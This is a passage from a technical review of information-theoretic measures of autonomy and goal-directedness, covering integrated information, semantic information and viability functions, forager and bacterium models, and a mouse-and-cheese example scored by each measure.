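The pebble was easy to exclude because the analysis started with X and Y. An observer who started with all three variables would find a closed system with an A* of 3 bits, which doesn't show that the pebble is independent of the pair. *Integrated information theory*, which began as a theory of consciousness, tests for this with a quantity called Φ. The observer cuts the system in two, replaces whatever crossed the cut with noise, and measures how much less the system constrains its own past and future. Φ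 is the loss from the cut that causes the smallest loss. Cutting off the pebble loses nothing, so Φ is 0 for all three variables together and above 0 for the pair.

Any *feed-forward* system, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, has a Φ of 0. The boundary of an autonomous entity encloses a set of parts with a higher Φ than any overlapping set.

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, applied integrated information theory to a model of the fission yeast cell cycle and found integrated systems of eight, six and three nodes. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, a critique that shares a co-author with the yeast study, recalculated Φ for the three-node system. The calculation requires breaking ties at several points, and the theory doesn't specify how. Different choices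 gave 244 values of Φ, from 0.00 to 0.83 bits, while the yeast study had published 0.09. A Φ of 0 would mean that the three nodes aren't integrated, so the published finding that they are depends on how the software broke ties.

Computing Φ is also infeasible for large systems. In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) avoided this problem by using a simplified version of Φ and a model that can be solved exactly, an infinite population of on-off units that tend to follow the majority. Integration grew without limit near the coupling strength at which the units start to agree. Aguilera and Di Paolo speculate that living things must stay near such critical points to remain integrated as they grow, but one very uniform model is weak evidence for that.

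### Ninety-seven evolved agents

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) computes these candidate measures on the same systems, small simulated agents that had to follow a winding path. Each agent had at most four hidden units, which were deterministic on-off gates, and evolution shaped both the connections and what each gate did. A symbol at each bend showed which way to turn. In the easiest condition, the symbols always meant the same thing. In the other two, which used two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it could work out the meanings and remember them.

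Albantakis ran evolution 50 times in each of three conditions and kept one agent from each run. Of these, 50, 31 and 16 agents respectively completed every path. These 97 agents looked equally competent from their behavior, but some had hidden units that fed back to one another, while others had only feed-forward connections between units.

The autonomy measure A, conditioned on the last four sensor readings, was close to 0 in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the other two, where the bit is probably the memory of what the symbols mean. A hardly varied between agents facing the same task, and Albantakis concludes that it reflected what the task demanded more than how a particular agent was built. The causal version, A*, which puts the agent into every possible state, varied a lot between agents on the same task and had a correlation of 0.99 with the variety of states the agent went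 through. Neither of the measures based on closure had a clear relationship with Φ. A measure of how far an agent's hidden units cause its movements didn't correlate with any other measure of autonomy.

Two agents that behave identically can therefore differ widely in autonomy, depending on the measure. The agents are tiny and their wiring is fixed during their lives, so the result may not carry over to larger systems or to ones that have to maintain themselves. But it shows that these formulas can't all estimate the same quantity.

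The study also exposed a problem with memory. The agent learned what the symbols mean from its environment, so an observer who conditions on a longer stretch of sensor readings may find that the environment explains the memory too, and the bit of autonomy disappears. With a long enough history, A may capture only random noise. Bertschinger's research report *Autonomy* (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and Albantakis argues that an observer shouldn't discount memory altogether, because it lets a system do more than react to its current input.

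*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a newer measure that averages the information a system's sensing carries about its later action and the information its action carries about its later sensing, so it resembles a mean of plasticity and empowerment. The measure is meant to detect whether sensing and acting belong to the loops that keep the system going. The paper treats closure as a hypothesis about a stated model, and recommends that the observer reconsider the choice of system whenever the result depends heavily on the boundary, the level of detail or the time scale.

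### A clock and a mouse

A clock can score high on autonomy without wanting anything. If its hand moves through twelve positions whatever happens around it, both A and A* are log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits and the information flow is 0. With 720 positions, A and A* rise to 9.49 bits. Albantakis and Tononi (2019) found in *Causal Composition* that small systems that cycle through all their possible states can have maximal overall information capacity however their parts are arranged. Φ doesn't reliably exclude clocks either, since the two bits that trade values are a two-position clock and their Φ is above 0.

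Suppose the cheese is on a random side in every trial and the mouse always goes to it. If the system's state is the side the mouse is on, the state copies the environment, so A and A* are both 0, their lowest possible value. MEG toward the cheese, however, is at its maximum. A and A* are also 0 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

A system that keeps something constant also scores low, because neither A nor A* can exceed the entropy of the system's next state. An animal that holds its body at 37 degrees in any weather scores about 0 if the observer records only its temperature, though many people would consider this a textbook case of pursuing a goal. Krakauer and colleagues list such self-regulation as a separate requirement for individuals, which their formulas don't capture.

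Autonomy does matter when an agent has to keep pursuing a goal after the cues are gone. Suppose the mouse smells the cheese and then enters a tunnel with no smell. If it keeps heading the right way, its heading at each step depends on its heading the step before, and A* in the tunnel is 1 bit. A mouse that only reacts to the present smell would wander. But a ball that rolls into the tunnel also keeps its direction, so an observer still needs a measure that refers to the cheese to identify the goal. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that an autonomous agent needs both a closed organisation and an internal objective that gives it a goal, and that so far only organisms have both.

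Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues for a tighter link. In an earlier experiment, simulated creatures had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and 13 of 50 evolved populations did this perfectly. Six of the 13 had brains with feedback, and the rest had purely feed-forward ones. An outside observer can describe all 13 as trying to catch small blocks. But Albantakis holds that a goal can mean something *to the system* only if the system is a single entity with its own causal borders. The feed-forward brains have a Φ of 0, so on this view they are not such entities.

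If that is right, a measure of behaviour can't detect goals in this sense. Albantakis accepts that a feed-forward network with enough parts and time could perform any task, and known-utility MEG would give two creatures that catch blocks perfectly the same score, whatever their wiring. But the argument depends on integrated information theory's account of what makes something one entity, and an observer doesn't need that account to predict which blocks a creature will catch.

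## Semantic information: what a system must know to keep existing

Albantakis tied a system's goals to its having causal borders of its own, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask what a system must know to keep existing. They scramble part of the information a system has about its environment, let events run their course, and check whether the system maintains itself as well as before. They call all the statistical correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic information*, and the part the system needs to maintain itself *semantic information*. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, describe the theory as adding a causal requirement to measures of autonomy like those of Krakauer and colleagues.

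### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

If somebody swaps rocks at random between fields, about as many will have crumbled to dust a year later as if they had stayed where they were. Any correlation between a rock and its original field makes almost no difference to whether the rock survives, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert give that information a very low value.

A hurricane is less stable than a rock, because it lasts only while energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. But swapping hurricanes between patches of warm sea under cold air would leave them in much the same condition an hour later, so their information also has a very low value.

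A bird that remembers where it hid food does depend on its information. In a randomly chosen forest, its memories would point to the wrong places, and it would be more likely to die within the year.

Dennett's lectern scores nothing on this test, because it would stay put in any lecture hall.

### The viability function and the scrambling

The observer first chooses a system, an environment and a length of time τ. S₀ and E₀ are the states of the system and the environment at the start, and S_τ is the system's state at the end. The observer also needs a *viability function*, a number for the degree to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the final state:

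V = −H(S_τ)

They chose entropy because there are far fewer ways to be alive than to be dead. By one estimate, there are about 2^46,000,000 times as many ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium as there are arrangements that make a living one. If a system's state is very unpredictable, it is therefore unlikely to be one of the few viable states. Write N for the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states and n for that of the viable ones. Then, approximately,

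P(viable) ≤ (N − H) / (N − n)

If a system has 2^100 possible states, of which 2^10 are viable, and an entropy of 55 bits, its chance of being viable can't be much more than 45/90, or 50%.

To scramble all the stored information, the observer pairs each system state with an environment drawn at random. To scramble part of it, the observer sorts the environment's states into groups and lets the system's state depend only on the group. This is a *coarse-graining*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define four quantities by comparing the results of different groupings:

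- The *value of information* is the viability without scrambling minus the viability after scrambling everything.
- The *information/viability curve* gives the highest viability that any grouping achieves for each amount of information it preserves.
- The *amount of semantic information* is the smallest amount of information that a grouping can preserve while leaving the viability unchanged.
- *Semantic efficiency* is that amount divided by all the information the system had.

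If a system knows which of two places has food (1 bit) and has another 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival, it has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of 1/1,001.

### Food in one of five places

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares, with food on one of them at random. The agent walks towards a target square, which at the start is the square with the food. It eats if it comes within one square of the food, and dies after five steps without eating.

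The agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But if the food is on square 2, 3 or 4, the agent can reach it without moving, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. The table shows what happens as the groups get coarser, leaving out the small chance in their model that the food vanishes:

| What the target still depends on | Information kept (bits) | Agents that starve by step 5 |
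| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact square | 2.32 | 0% |
| Whether the food is on square 1, on square 5 or in between | 1.37 | 0% |
| Whether it is on squares 1–2 or 3–5 | 0.97 | 6.7% |
| Whether it is on square 1 or not | 0.72 | 10% |
| Nothing | 0 | 24% |

The amount of semantic information is 1.37 bits, and the efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6. The theory also defines a particular state's *semantic content*, which is what that state is information about. Under the grouping in the second row, an agent whose target is square 2 is equally likely to be in a world with food on square 2, 3 or 4, and that distribution is the semantic content of having square 2 as the target.

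The value of the information is 22.1 bits in the full model, mostly because of an assumption about death. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, so a 24% chance of starving adds about 24 bits of entropy. If they had chosen 1,000 bits, the value would have been roughly ten times as high. The 1.37-bit figure would not have changed, since it depends only on which information affects survival.

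Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried an agent that walks away from its target. Its information has a value of −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer without it. They count this as a strength of the theory, since philosophers have long wanted an account on which information can mislead. But the amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits and the efficiency is still 0.6, because scrambling the information changes the agent's viability whether it approaches the target or avoids it. Like unsigned MEG, these two measures don't distinguish success from reliable failure, so an observer also needs the sign of the value.

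### Stored and observed information

In this example, the agent has all its information at the start, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *stored* semantic information. A bacterium that follows a chemical trail keeps acquiring new information as it swims. For *observed* semantic information, they leave the starting states alone and scramble what the system picks up along the way, measured by *transfer entropy*:

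I(S_{t+1}; E_t given S_t), added up over all the steps

Each term is the information flow from the previous section, so an informationally closed system has no observed semantic information. A clock has a high autonomy score, but it would run the same way in any room, so it has no semantic information of either kind.

The opposite happens with the animal that keeps its temperature constant, which scored about 0 on autonomy. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold, and the animal is already sweating or shivering to suit it. Its temperature ends up normal, and the only uncertainty in its final state is the 1 bit of whether it is sweating or shivering. Swapping animals between climates at random leaves half of them with the wrong response, and they end up too hot or too cold. This adds a second bit of entropy, so the animal's information about the weather is worth 1 bit.

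### What a bit costs

Choosing entropy as the viability function also lets Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare the work needed to acquire information with the benefit it provides. Thermodynamics requires at least kT ln 2 of work to acquire one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two equally likely places and a system has time to visit only one. Without the bit of information that specifies the location, the system misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. That is enough energy to acquire more than 10^26 bits at the thermodynamic minimum.

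The *thermodynamic multiplier* is the value of the information divided by its total amount. It is 22.1/2.32 = 9.5 for the agent that seeks food and −5.9 for the one that avoids it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the amount of information gives only a theoretical minimum for the energy needed to acquire it. The system may use much more energy, or something else may supply it.

### Existence as a goal

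Relevant information also measures how little a system can know and still do well, but the observer has to supply the utility function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, not for the system. They also reject the view that evolution supplies the goal. On that view, a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because frogs that snapped at such spots left more offspring. That account can't apply to anything that didn't evolve, and it makes meaning depend on the past, whereas they want it to depend only on what the system does now. Using self-maintenance as the goal seems to avoid both problems, and a system has to maintain itself to pursue any other goal.

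In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say that the viability function emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment and isn't a utility function imposed from outside. The 2018 paper is more cautious. It emphasises that the scientist chooses the viability function, but gives three reasons why this is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function. A viability function has to make sense for every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy. A system must keep existing to achieve almost any other goal. And it may be possible to derive the function objectively, for instance from the states a system tends to settle into.

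The first reason seems the strongest to me. MEG gives a high score to any regular behaviour if the observer may choose a utility function to fit it, which an observer who must apply one viability function to everything can't do. But this constraint on the observer doesn't show that the system is *trying* to survive. Under the theory, a bird and a rock have the same goal, and they are distinguished by whether they need information to achieve it.

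In practice, researchers have also chosen a new viability function for almost every system. They have used a forager's expected lifetime, the share of simulated bacteria still alive, and the share of a planet's habitable area that life covers. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues, 2025) treats a cancer cell as the system and the drug around it as the environment, and bases viability on how well a dose works. This may help find the part of a dose that makes no difference, but the goal is the doctor's. With such a viability function, the theory is another way to measure the information a task requires.

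### Searching for agents

The score depends on the observer's choice of boundary, timescale and starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the choices that maximize semantic information. They propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so the search would identify agents automatically. It would resemble Krakauer and colleagues' search for individuals, but its criterion would be information's effect on survival. It wouldn't require anyone to specify which parts are sensors or muscles, or whether the system has an internal model.

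They didn't carry out such a search, and they leave open which quantity it should maximise. The choice matters. Suppose that a hammer falls on the left or the right at random, and that the search settles on a starting distribution in which a rock is always on the other side. The rock then has 1 bit of information about the hammer. Scrambling it would crush the rock half the time, so the stored information is very valuable, though the rock has done nothing to get it or use it. The observed version gives the right answer, a transfer entropy of 0, because once an observer knows which side the rock is on, the hammer's position doesn't help predict the rock's next state.

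A search over starting distributions should therefore probably maximise observed information or consider only distributions that actually occur. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say only that a lot of semantic information is necessary for being alive, and perhaps not sufficient.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed application. Its forager crosses a square world in a straight line, burning fuel, until it detects food within 4 units. It then turns towards the food and collects it once within 1 unit. The researchers added noise to the direction, spreading the error evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, so that each detection gave the forager log₂(1/η) bits. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise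 levels.

Small errors made almost no difference, but beyond a certain point lifetimes dropped steeply. The drop begins when errors are large enough to make the forager miss its food. A forager heading for food 4 units away still passes within 1 unit of it if its angle is off by at most arcsin(1/4), or 14.5 degrees. That error corresponds to η = 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection, which Sowinski and colleagues call the *semantic threshold*. The threshold was the same at six speeds and with four ways of wandering between detections. Each additional bit lengthened the forager's life most near the threshold.

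The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two distances, which makes it easy to predict but odd as a measure of what the forager needs to know. Reaching a more distant target requires more accurate aim, so if the forager could detect food from 8 units away instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 4.6 bits even though the forager's need for food would be the same.

The threshold also differs from the amount of semantic information in the 2018 definition. A perfect sensor gives infinitely many bits because it specifies a direction exactly. Any noise makes the forager's path slightly longer and its life slightly shorter. No smaller amount of information leaves viability exactly unchanged, so under the strict definition all of the infinitely many bits are semantic. Sowinski and colleagues avoid this by looking for the point where the loss becomes large. For continuous systems, an observer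 has to decide how much loss to ignore, and the measured amount of semantic information depends on that decision.

A forager with a useless sensor doesn't starve at once, because it runs into some food by accident. If it started with half a tank and never ate, it would survive for half the time a full tank lasts. At the speed in the main simulation, the researchers' formula raises that fraction to 0.83. As the speed approaches 2.5 times that value, the forager runs into so much food that it becomes practically immortal without any information. The information a system needs therefore depends on how readily its environment supplies what it needs to survive.

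### Bacteria, synthetic cells and daisies

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the theory to a simulated bacterium that follows a moving source of nutrients. At each step the bacterium counts the nutrients on its own square and the neighbouring ones. If the count has fallen or is zero, it moves at random. Otherwise it continues in the same direction. It loses a twentieth of its full weight per step, so it starves after twenty steps without food. They found that the amount of information the bacterium could use to improve its chances of survival depended strongly on conditions in its environment. The simulation is more realistic than the forager in one respect, because the bacterium senses only whether there is more or less food than before, not where the food is.

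The first application, by Ruzzante and others in 2023, was to synthetic cells, artificial capsules that researchers hope to program to detect signals from cancer cells and make a drug in response. In that study, semantic information means the information such a cell must have to complete its task. Brand and colleagues criticise the study for leaving out the continuing exchange of information between the cell and its surroundings, and for using a model so simple that it may not generalise to real systems. Bartlett and colleagues think synthetic cells would be a good platform for experiments, but so far all applications have been models or simulations.

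*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the theory to a whole biosphere, a model planet on which daisies affect the climate they live in. Plotting viability against the correlation between the daisies and their environment gives a plateau and a sharp decline, much like the forager's. The paper doesn't claim a strict semantic threshold, because it didn't scramble the information and run a full comparison. Without that comparison, the plot can't show which way the influence runs, since the daisies may lose their correlation with the climate because they are dying.

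### Low entropy and staying alive

A system needs low entropy to stay within a small set of viable states, but low entropy isn't enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can be in a very predictable state that isn't viable, and that a human could turn into a rhinoceros without losing viability by this measure, since both have low entropy. The rhinoceros case isn't a serious objection, but death can also lower entropy. If a starved bird freezes solid in a cold forest, its frozen body may well have lower entropy than its living one. The memory that keeps the bird alive would then have a negative value.

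One could instead define viability as the probability of being in a viable state, which would give the right answer for the bird. But this definition requires a list of the viable states, which is extremely difficult to produce even for *E. coli*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider using the distance from thermal equilibrium, but a system that exchanges energy with both a hot and a cold source has no equilibrium state from which to measure that distance.

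### Goals other than survival

A chess program can know the exact position on the board and use it to win, but the computer would hold together just as well if the program lost, so the program's knowledge of the board contains no semantic information. A well-fed mouse that goes to the cheese every time has the maximum MEG toward cheese, but if it would survive without the cheese, its knowledge of where the cheese is contains no semantic information either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that nearly every goal requires staying in existence. This explains why a system with goals would usually also need to survive, but their theory still doesn't count information that serves only the other goals.

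Reproduction is the most important of these for biology. Bartlett and colleagues discuss a related quantity for populations, the *fitness value of information*. Suppose that half of all years are wet and half dry, and that each of a plant's seeds suits one kind of year and dies in the other. With no forecast, the best long-run policy is to produce equal numbers of both kinds of seed, so half the seeds die every year. A perfect forecast doubles the number that survive, which adds 1 bit to the growth rate in base-2 logarithms. A forecast that is right 80% of the time carries 0.278 bits of information, and if the plant makes 80% of its seeds to suit the forecast, its growth rate rises by 0.278 bits per year. In such cases, the gain in growth rate equals the information in the forecast. The measure still assumes a goal, which is growth instead of survival.

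### Where the system ends, and when

The agent in the row of five squares can't starve before its fifth step, so if τ is 4, its information about the food has a value of only about 1 bit, instead of 22.1. The model contains only one piece of food, so by the tenth step every agent has starved with or without the information, and its value is again almost zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert advise choosing a timescale on which information affects survival, which for humans is somewhere between a tenth of a second (the fastest reactions) and a hundred years. That range is so wide that a person's knowledge of a hidden tumour might have no value over a day but a great deal over ten years.

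Changing the system's boundary can change whether information has a positive or negative value. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. Scrambling its information about the bear's location would probably have made it miss and survive, so this information has a negative value for the bee. For the whole colony, the same information has a positive value because it helps protect the nest. A search for the boundary with the most semantic information would probably select the colony in this case and the single bee when it is looking for nectar for itself.

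## One example scored by each measure

Most of the measures so far came with examples of their own, which makes their scores hard to compare. The original mouse can take nearly all of them at once. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse sees which, and it makes one move. Here are five mice that differ only in how they choose:

| Mouse | Average optimisation power | MEG toward the cheese | MEG toward its own move | Information used | Value of information | Empowerment |
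| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of information is a difference between two probabilities. Everything else is in bits. Write p for the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, q for its overall chance of going left, and H(p) for the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The columns then come from these sums:

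- Average optimisation power: p, since getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0.
- MEG toward the cheese: 1 − H(p).
- MEG toward its own move: 1 − H(q), since the utility may depend only on where the mouse goes.
- Information used: the mutual information between the cheese's side and the move.
- Value of information: p minus the chance of eating after an experimenter swaps mice between rooms, so that each one acts on what it saw somewhere else. That chance is 0.5 for all five.
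- Empowerment: log₂ of the number of places the mouse can reach, with the cheese's side fixed.

### Luck

The random mouse scores half a bit of optimisation power on average and zero on MEG. Optimisation power measures how good the result is, and this mouse gets a good result half the time. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts the mouse's moves, and no goal predicts random moves better than chance.

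The average score from luck depends on the number of outcomes, so an observer can't correct for it by always subtracting half a bit. If N outcomes are equally likely and no two are equally good, a random choice scores log₂ N − (1/N) log₂ N! bits on average. That is 0.5 for two outcomes and 1.09 for eight, and it approaches 1.44 as N grows. A mouse that wanders at random into one of eight rooms therefore scores higher on average than a mouse that always picks the room with the cheese out of two, which scores 1 bit.

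A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested scoring the outcomes against the default as before, then subtracting the average score they would get if the mouse's own behaviour were the default. For these mice the result is p(1 + log₂ p), which gives 1, 0.54, 0, 0 and 0. Luck no longer affects the score, but the avoiding mouse now ties with the random one. A mouse that gets the cheese 20% of the time scores −0.26, lower than a mouse that never gets it.

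### Following and avoiding

The avoiding mouse has the widest spread of scores. Its optimisation power is the lowest possible, its MEG is the highest possible, and the value of its information is negative. The mouse knows where the cheese is, and the measures differ in whether they also count how much that knowledge helps it.

Information used doesn't capture the difference because its formula doesn't include the value of cheese. MEG's formula does, but MEG also allows predictors that prefer the worse option. With the optional sign correction from MacDermott and colleagues, this mouse would score −1 instead of 1.

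Its information has negative value for the same reason as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of an agent that walks away from its target. But the value in the table is negative because the viability function there is the chance of eating. Their main definition uses minus the entropy of the final state. If "fed" and "hungry" are the only two states, that definition gives 1, 0.28, 0, 1 and 0, the same values as MEG toward the cheese, because a mouse that is certain to go hungry is as predictable as one that is certain to eat.

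Their food-seeking model avoids this by giving the dead state a large entropy. If being hungry carries 100 bits of internal entropy in this example, following the cheese scores 51 bits and avoiding it scores −49. The scores have opposite signs again, but only because the observer built into the model that hunger is a disorderly state.

### Left, or the cheese

The mouse that always goes left scores 0 toward the cheese and 1 toward its own move, and the mouse that follows the cheese scores the reverse. *Measuring Optimization Power* helps explain this with the example of a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it to the setting that saves the world removes one bit of uncertainty. Physics requires that uncertainty to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about.

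The only uncertainty is one bit, which side the cheese is on. A mouse that follows the cheese eats whichever side it is on, but the mouse's position becomes as random as the cheese's. A mouse that always goes left has a fixed position, and whether it eats depends on chance. MEG toward a single variable is high only if the mouse has made that variable predictable.

If the utility may depend on both the move and the cheese's side, the scores are 1, 0.28, 1, 1 and 0, the highest that any class of goals can give. These are also the sums of "MEG toward its own move" and "information used". For a single decision this always holds:

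1 − H(move given side) = [1 − H(move)] + I(side; move)

The first part is how much the mouse favours one direction overall, and the second is how much its direction depends on the cheese. (With n possible moves, log₂ n replaces the 1s.)

This also clarifies MacDermott and colleagues' remark that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is expressive enough. The mouse that follows the cheese is deterministic but scores 0 toward its own move. It reaches the maximum only if the utility function also depends on which side the cheese is on.

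The left-going mouse may not deserve its score of 1. Yudkowsky sees no need to say that a coin that always comes up heads *wants* to, since "it always comes up heads" predicts just as much. He thinks describing a system by its goal is better than describing it mechanically when an observer can disturb the system and lose track of its intermediate steps, yet still predict where it will end up. If an experimenter put a box in the mouse's way, climbing over it or going round it to reach the left side would give some support to the idea that the mouse wants to be there, while walking into the box and stopping would not. All the scores in the table come from undisturbed trials, so they are the same for both kinds of mouse.

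### When the cheese is usually on the left

Some of the columns agree only because the cheese is evenly placed. MEG toward the cheese matches information used in every row, and the value of information is always average optimisation power minus 0.5. Keeping the mice's habits but putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, as in the example for relevant information, breaks both patterns:

| Mouse | Average optimisation power | MEG toward the cheese | MEG toward its own move | Information used | Value of information |
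| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.180 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Always goes left | 0.9 | 0.531 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | −0.180 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Optimisation power, like MEG, compares the left-going mouse with a random one and gives it a good score. The value of information compares the left-going mouse with the same mouse after the swap between rooms. That mouse still goes left and eats 90% of the time, so the value is 0.

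The swap matters less than before for the following mouse. The mouse now acts on the cheese's side in another room, but the cheese is usually on the left in both rooms, so the mouse still eats 82% of the time. Knowing where the cheese is on a particular trial adds only the remaining 18 percentage points. Empowerment is still 1 bit for all five mice because the cheese's usual position doesn't change where a mouse can go.

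### What a mouse could do

Empowerment is the only measure that gives every mouse the same score, because it measures what they could do rather than what they do. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own even with no bottle to open. Similarly, the left-going mouse has one bit of control that it never uses. The scores change only if an experimenter changes the room. For instance, closing off the right side would cut all five scores to 0.

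The 1 for the mouse that follows the cheese 80% of the time does rest on an assumption, which is that its mistakes happen when it chooses. They could happen elsewhere. Its nose might report the wrong side one time in five, or its feet might slip the wrong way one time in five. With the cheese evenly placed again:

| Where the mistakes happen | Average optimisation power | MEG toward the cheese | Information used | Value of information | Empowerment |
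| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the choice | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 1 |
| In the nose | 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 1 |
| In the feet | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

All three mice eat equally often, so the two columns that depend only on eating don't change. MEG rises to 1 for the mouse with the bad nose if the observer models it as sensing only the smell, because always following the smell is then the only best policy. If the observer models it as seeing the cheese itself, MEG goes back to 0.28. For the mouse with slippery feet, the observer has to count the intended move as the decision. The mouse always intends the right move, so MEG and information used are both 1, but it sometimes slips, so it has only 0.28 bits of control over where it ends up.

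Recording only where the cheese was and where the mouse went gives the same data for all three. Telling them apart requires an experiment, such as using a rougher floor or a smellier cheese.

The 0.28 under "information used" may also be the most information the mouse can use per choice. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) uses the mutual information between what a person senses and how they move to measure the processing behind the behaviour, and assumes that this processing has an upper bound. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse limited to 0.278 bits per choice can't choose correctly more than 80% of the time, even if it wants the cheese as much as a mouse that never misses.

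### Measures that need more than one move

The measures of autonomy have no column because they quantify how well a system's present state predicts its next one, and a single choice has only an outcome. Treating the starting position as the present state doesn't help, because every mouse starts in the middle and so the position can't predict anything.

If the trial is repeated and the system's state is the side the mouse is on after each trial, the following and avoiding mice still score 0. The other four-fifths mouse and the random one also score 0, because their sides, too, are unpredictable from one trial to the next. The left-going mouse scores 0 because its side never varies. A sixth mouse that alternates between left and right would score 1 bit if the observer counts both starting sides as possible, although it gets the cheese only half the time and scores 0 for MEG toward it.

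Description length needs a longer record for another reason. Writing down one move takes 1 bit. Naming a goal from a list of four (the cheese, away from the cheese, left, right) takes 2 bits before the observer has described any behaviour, so naming a goal can't shorten the description of a single trial.

On a longer record, the code that names the goal and then records the exceptions can pay off. Leaving out the planner, which is tiny here, it is shorter than listing the moves from the fifth trial on for a mouse that always follows the cheese. For the 80% mouse it takes about fifteen. After twenty trials the savings on a 20-bit list are:

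| Mouse | Moves that fit the goal | Bits saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the cheese | 20 | 13.6 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 16 | 1.4 |
| Always goes left | 20 | 13.6 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 20 | 13.6 |
| Moves at random | 10 | −3.9 |

The left-going mouse scores as well as the mouse that follows the cheese only because its goal is on the list. If the list contained only the cheese, the left-going mouse would look random. The avoiding mouse would still score well, because "none of the moves fit" is as short a message as "all of the moves fit".

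After a thousand trials, the saving is 0.99 bits per trial for the mouse that always follows the cheese and 0.27 bits for the mouse that follows it 80% of the time. These savings are close to the mice's MEG scores of 1 and 0.28.
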